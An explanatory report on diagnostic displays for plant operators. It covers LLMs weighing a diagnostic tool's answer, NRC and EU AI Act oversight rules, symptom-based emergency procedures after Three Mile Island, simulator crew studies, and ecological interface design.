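None of this tests the displays on licensed reactor crews, so a designer choosing one has to rely on reasoning and on experiments with other displays.

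### When a language model gives the final answer

Designers could go further than Argonne and let the language model weigh the diagnostic tool's answer against the readings and show only its own conclusion. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* tested this design with seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
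| --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the tool's answer | 77.4% |
| Diagnostic tool alone | 83.3% |
| At least one of the two separate answers | 92.8% |

The language models did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone, mainly because they kept their own wrong diagnoses. In 295 cases a model was wrong on its own and the tool was right, and the model failed to correct itself in 140 of them. Models switched from a correct diagnosis to the tool's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. Explicitly instructing the models to arbitrate between the two diagnoses did not remove the gap.

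The last row suggests a better display. A screen that showed both answers whenever they differed would have included the true cause about 93% of the time, in at most two lines. Operators would still have to choose between the two answers, which the experiment did not test because it had no operators. It also used equal numbers of runs for all six plant states, so it does not show whether showing both answers would help with rare faults in particular.

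### What US guidance and EU law ask for

The NRC issued the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control-room displays, in January 2026. The third revision, from 2020, has nine recommendations specifically for operator support systems, which include keeping a record of every rule the software used. When the software cannot solve a problem, it should, if possible, show the operator what further knowledge it would need.

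None of the nine deals with the order of candidate causes. The NRC suggests a certainty scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), on which a stuck valve at 3% would score very low. More helpfully, the chapter on automation recommends that operators be able to ask what a situation means, what led to it and what its consequences are. It also suggests a colour code for how far operators can currently rely on the automation, which would turn from green to yellow when conditions differ from those the designers had in mind. A display that showed the consequences of every cause without being asked would satisfy the guidelines and keep the valve in view.

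Another recommendation addresses the outdated advice that Hanna and colleagues' program gave. A computerised procedure should not display an instruction to start a pump if it can determine that the pump is already running. The same would apply to a valve that the crew had already opened.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, the licensing rule for advanced US reactors that the NRC completed in 2026 explicitly requires human factors engineering, which fits equipment to the people who use it.

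The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law but less specific about displays. Its human oversight provisions, given in amended form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

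A preferred-only display could probably meet these requirements, since the article doesn't call for alternative diagnoses. But an unlabelled ranking by expected loss may conflict with the requirement to support correct interpretation, because an operator could easily mistake it for a ranking by probability.

Manzey and colleagues' experiments with warned students showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address how design and context contribute to the bias. The order and number of possible causes shown on a screen are design choices that can contribute to it.

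Whether the Act covers a plant display depends largely on what the display is for. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water as high-risk. That could include a display in a nuclear power station, but one in a chemical works that supplies none of these would have to fall under another category to count as high-risk.

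The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of "safety component". The definition now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes software that only helps users with matters unrelated to safety. A program that diagnoses a loss of coolant would probably qualify, but one that suggests ways to save fuel probably would not. The amendment lists expert systems among the types of AI that assessment bodies may examine, so rule-based programs like Hanna and colleagues' are not exempt merely because they don't learn from data.

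The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Some of those products, such as machinery, have separate arrangements. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A power company that installs a diagnostic display in mid-2027 could therefore run it for years before Article 14 applies.

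## Can operators act safely before they know the cause?

The President's Commission found that the crew at Three Mile Island could have saved the core by leaving the emergency injection running, even without knowing that the relief valve was stuck. If operators can usually protect a plant before they identify the fault, it matters less whether a display shows them one possible cause or 40. Emergency procedures since 1979 have followed this idea by basing the crew's response on symptoms. Some experimental displays also apply it by showing physical balances that a fault will upset even if no engineer ever listed that fault.

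### From naming the event to reading the symptoms

Before the accident, operators had to diagnose an event to know which procedure to use. An operator who had not thought of a stuck relief valve had no reason to open the procedure for one. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis was little help if the equipment named in the procedure was out of order.

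The NRC issued a combined list of changes in October 1980. *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, a letter to reactor owners from Eisenhut, the agency's director of licensing, then clarified what the agency expected, including upgraded emergency procedures and a display of the plant's main safety readings. Reactor manufacturers were analysing accidents again as a basis for the new procedures. According to the NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures*, NRC staff had to analyse selected events themselves to check the manufacturers' methods. That check was important because a procedure based on symptoms still depends on someone having worked out what the symptoms mean.

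The new procedures protect a short list of safety functions. At plants with Westinghouse reactors there are six, in this order of priority:

| Safety function | What the crew must ensure | Typical readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subcriticality | The chain reaction stays shut down | Neutron detectors |
| Core cooling | Water covers the core and carries its heat away | Temperature above the core, water level in the reactor vessel |
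| Heat sink | The steam generators remove heat from the primary loop | Steam generator levels, feedwater flow |
| Integrity | Cold water and high pressure do not crack the reactor vessel | Primary temperature and pressure |
| Containment | The reactor building holds in radioactive material | Pressure and radiation in the building |
| Inventory | The primary loop holds the right amount of water | Pressuriser level, water level in the reactor vessel |

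Each function has a colour, from green for satisfactory to red for the most serious threat, and when a function is red, the crew goes to a procedure for restoring it. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, recorded a crew that described its situation as yellow on core cooling, green on subcriticality and red on heat sink. A crew can give such a summary without knowing what has failed.

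The procedures have two columns. The left column lists what the operator should check and the expected result, and the right column gives the action to take if the result is different.

### Falling pressure with a rising level

At one of the plants that Roth and colleagues studied, the procedure could require emergency injection after a reactor trip if primary pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch, the pressuriser was less than 4% full, or the water was within 30 °F of boiling. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had a different make of reactor, so its limits would have differed, but these rules show how such a procedure would have applied to the accident.

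When the operators throttled the injection at 279 seconds, the pressuriser level was high and rising. The level was therefore no reason to inject, but it did not override the other two rules. The pressure had already fallen below 1,830 before the pumps started at 122 seconds, so the pumps had to stay on.

The boiling rule would soon have given the same answer. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, so a loop can start to boil without getting any hotter. Suppose the water is at 580 °F:

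| Pressure (pounds per square inch) | Boiling point | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,255 | 654 °F | 74 °F |
| 1,650 | 610 °F | 30 °F |
| 1,500 | 598 °F | 18 °F |
| 1,300 | 579 °F | None |

The crew would have had to inject water at any pressure below about 1,650, whatever the level gauge showed. The instruction would have been the same for a stuck relief valve, a cracked pipe or a leaking pump seal. Before the operators throttled them, the pumps delivered about three times as much water as the leak lost on average. More water would have escaped at a higher pressure, but the pumps could probably have kept up while the crew looked for the cause.

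### Crews with misleading symptoms

Simulator studies show how well this works when the readings are misleading. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes one test in which crews lost all their feedwater. (HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how often operators will fail at a task.) The crews were supposed to start "bleed and feed" once the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. This procedure pumps cold water into the primary loop and lets hot water out through the relief valves. But two of the level gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the steam generators emptied, so a crew that waited for the gauges to fall below 12% would never have started it.

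All ten crews nevertheless started bleed and feed no later than 25 minutes after the steam generators had boiled dry. High pressure in the primary loop was another reason to start, so some crews may have done so without recognising that the gauges were false. Having two separate triggers protects against a broken instrument.

Roth and colleagues ran a test closer to Three Mile Island, in which crews lost their feedwater while a relief valve leaked. To get water from another pump, the crews had to lower the pressure in the steam generators, which cooled the primary loop and reduced its pressure. The first signs of the leak therefore looked like effects of the crews' own actions. The procedures covered the loss of feedwater but did not explain how to find the leak.

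Five of eight crews worked out that the pressuriser was leaking from the top. One of them saw the level rising while the pressure fell, looked for a single fault that would explain both, and closed the block valve before the collecting tank burst. One of the other three crews noticed the same symptoms but treated them as separate problems, including a possible failed seal. It never found the leak, and the tank burst, releasing radioactive water into the reactor building.

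At a second plant, three of ten crews shut the block valve at the same time as the relief valve, so they never had a leak. Five of the other seven found the leak. Across the two plants, ten of 15 crews found it, 15 years after an accident had made this valve famous.

Roth and colleagues judged that even the crews that missed the leak, if they followed every step of the procedures literally, would eventually have reached an instruction that prevented severe core damage, but only after conditions had become much worse. At the first plant, that instruction came only when the water level in the reactor vessel fell below 40%. A caution in the procedure allowed crews to start injection earlier if conditions degraded, but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they thought they had to wait for an explicit limit.

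### When the right action depends on the cause

At the second plant, crews also faced a protective action that could do harm. They eventually restored some feedwater and returned to the normal procedure for a reactor trip. One step required emergency injection if the pressure was below 1,830. It was, but starting injection could have cut off the feedwater they had just recovered.

All seven crews that reached this step skipped the injection because they believed that cooling the loop was the only reason the pressure was low. Five crews were right, but the other two still had a leaking relief valve and needed the injection. One of these two started it later, when the water came too close to boiling. In the other, most of the crew were in on the experiment, and the one person being tested had not noticed the problem by the time the simulation ended.

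An eighth crew made the opposite mistake by following a rule literally. Cooling had lowered the pressuriser level below 4%, so the crew started injection although there was no leak. Neither following the procedure nor overruling it was always safe. The right choice depended on whether the cause was cooling or a leak, and symptom-based procedures are meant to spare crews that kind of question.

Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written for the NRC, had found the new approach promising in theory but warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which could lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response.

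Some leaks also have to be found and closed. Roth and colleagues simulated a leak of primary water into a connected low-pressure cooling system. In one version, a pipe then broke in a neighbouring building. Pumps cannot recover water lost there, as they could if it collected at the bottom of the reactor building, so injection keeps the core covered only while the stored supply lasts. The procedure included a step to identify and isolate the leak but no instructions for doing so. In another version, some crews could not reach the relevant procedure because the symptoms appeared in a different order from the one its writers had expected.

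Most crews found these leaks using diagrams and alarm printouts. One crew had particular trouble because its supervisor knew that part of the cooling system was out of service and assumed that someone had also closed it off. Nobody corrected him, and the crew never isolated the leaking part.

Crews also used their understanding of the plant to catch mistakes. Three of 20 crews missed a branch in the loss-of-feedwater procedures, and all three noticed two steps later, when they reached an instruction that made no sense for their situation. Another crew found an error in the procedure, which would have sent them to the instructions for a ruptured steam generator tube because there was no radiation alarm. It should have sent them there only if there was one. Operators who had stopped thinking about causes would probably have followed the wrong instructions for longer.

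### Displays built on physical balances

Procedures specify what a crew should do once a reading crosses a limit. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, is meant to help operators notice and understand a problem, including one that nobody anticipated. The designer works out which physical relations must hold in the plant and draws them on the screen. Unlike transparency, which concerns the automation's behavior, this approach shows operators what the plant is doing.

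The simplest relation is a mass balance. Water that enters a vessel must either leave it or stay there:

```
imbalance = (flow in − flow out) − rate at which the stored water rises
```

The imbalance should be zero. One of the simulated emergencies in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* shows why this could help. A feedwater pump was running and its meter showed full flow, but an open valve diverted all the water away from the steam generators. No indicator in the control room showed the valve's position. Because the meter showed flow, the plant computer did not turn the heat sink status red.

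Suppose the meter shows 500 gallons a minute going into a steam generator and the equivalent of 200 leaving as steam. The stored water should rise by 300 gallons a minute, but it falls by 200. The imbalance is 300 − (−200) = 500 gallons a minute, which equals the metered inflow, so an operator can see that the water is not arriving, even if no engineer thought of that valve. An energy balance does the same for heat, for example by comparing the heat steam loses in a condenser with the heat the cooling water gains.

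This partly avoids the problem that a model's list cannot contain every failure. But the balance only shows that something is wrong with the water or the measurements. A false flow meter reading would produce the same imbalance of 500 gallons a minute, so the operator would still have to find out whether the problem was in the water or the measurements.

Faults in equipment on standby may not upset any balance. At Three Mile Island, no water was supposed to flow through the auxiliary feedwater lines before the accident, so a mass balance would not have revealed their closed valves until the crew needed them. Instrument errors can also hide small leaks. If 15,000 gallons a minute flow in and out of a system and each meter is accurate to within 1%, the balance can be off by 300 gallons a minute with no leak.

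The designer also has to measure the right thing. At Three Mile Island, a mass balance that took the pressuriser level as the amount of water in the primary loop would have wrongly shown the loop filling up. A graph of temperature against pressure, with the boiling curve drawn on it, would have been much harder to misread, because the crew could have watched the water approach the curve.

### A test with six licensed crews

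Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested such displays on six licensed crews in a full simulator of a boiling water reactor, a type whose core boils water to drive the turbine directly. The crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. They used three kinds of display:

- Traditional displays reproduced the panels of the plant on screens.
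- Advanced displays added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
- Ecological displays showed physical relations, including balances of mass and energy.

Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures covered and three with faults that the procedures could not resolve. In each scenario, operators had five to ten minutes to detect the fault before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. Experts had listed the best responses beforehand, and one of these experts awarded up to three points for each response on the list. Lau and colleagues then adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators had found the work.

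| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults covered by procedures | Little difference | Little difference |
| Faults not covered by procedures | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

Average scores across all four situations did not differ significantly between the three displays (p = 0.41). The evidence for the ecological displays comes from the pattern in the table, which was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong in about one in 50 such experiments.

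The advantage is more impressive than its size suggests. It appeared before any alarm and with a fault that the procedures did not cover, where a list of causes is least likely to help. The operators also had only about seven hours of training on the new displays, whereas they already knew the traditional layout from their own plant.

However, each display had only six scores in each of the four situations, one from each crew. The theory had also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when operators have to solve the problem, but none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggest that the operators were then mostly carrying out actions they had already planned, and that the controls worked the same way on every display. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the results. An equally simple one is that the displays help people notice an unfamiliar fault but not deal with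 it.

The ecological displays covered only the secondary side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operators and provide little evidence about a leak in a reactor's primary loop. Lau and colleagues called for tests that include the primary side, start-up and shutdown. An earlier study by Jamieson with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator supported many of the laboratory findings in favour of ecological displays, so the evidence does not come from these six crews alone. But neither experiment shows how an ecological display compares with a list of candidate causes, or whether operators do better with both.

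### What a list of causes is still for

Once a crew has a procedure that protects the core and a display that shows where the balance has failed, it needs a list of causes mainly when different causes call for different actions. Suppose 40 faults could explain a falling pressure. Thirty require only injection, six also require closing the block valve, and four require isolating a connected system. In the first minutes, the operator has to choose among these three responses, so the display could group the causes by response and leave the individual faults for later.

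The faults have to be grouped correctly, and somebody has to know what each one does to the plant. An unmodelled failure would not be in any group, but the limits on pressure and boiling would still apply.

Two lines on the display, "pressure low because of your cooling" and "leak at the top of the pressuriser", would have been enough for the crews that had to decide about injection at the second plant. The display could have added that a rising level with falling pressure points to the leak. Roth and colleagues recommend aids like these, which help operators separate the effects of their own actions from those of a fault. They also suggest showing crews an action's side effects beforehand, such as the loss of feedwater that injection could cause.

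A longer list of possible causes becomes useful once the safety functions are stable, because an engineer planning repairs can spend hours on it while the pumps keep the core covered. A leak outside the reactor building is an exception, because it keeps draining the stored water. The display should show the crew such causes early, even if injection has restored the pressure and every other reading looks better.
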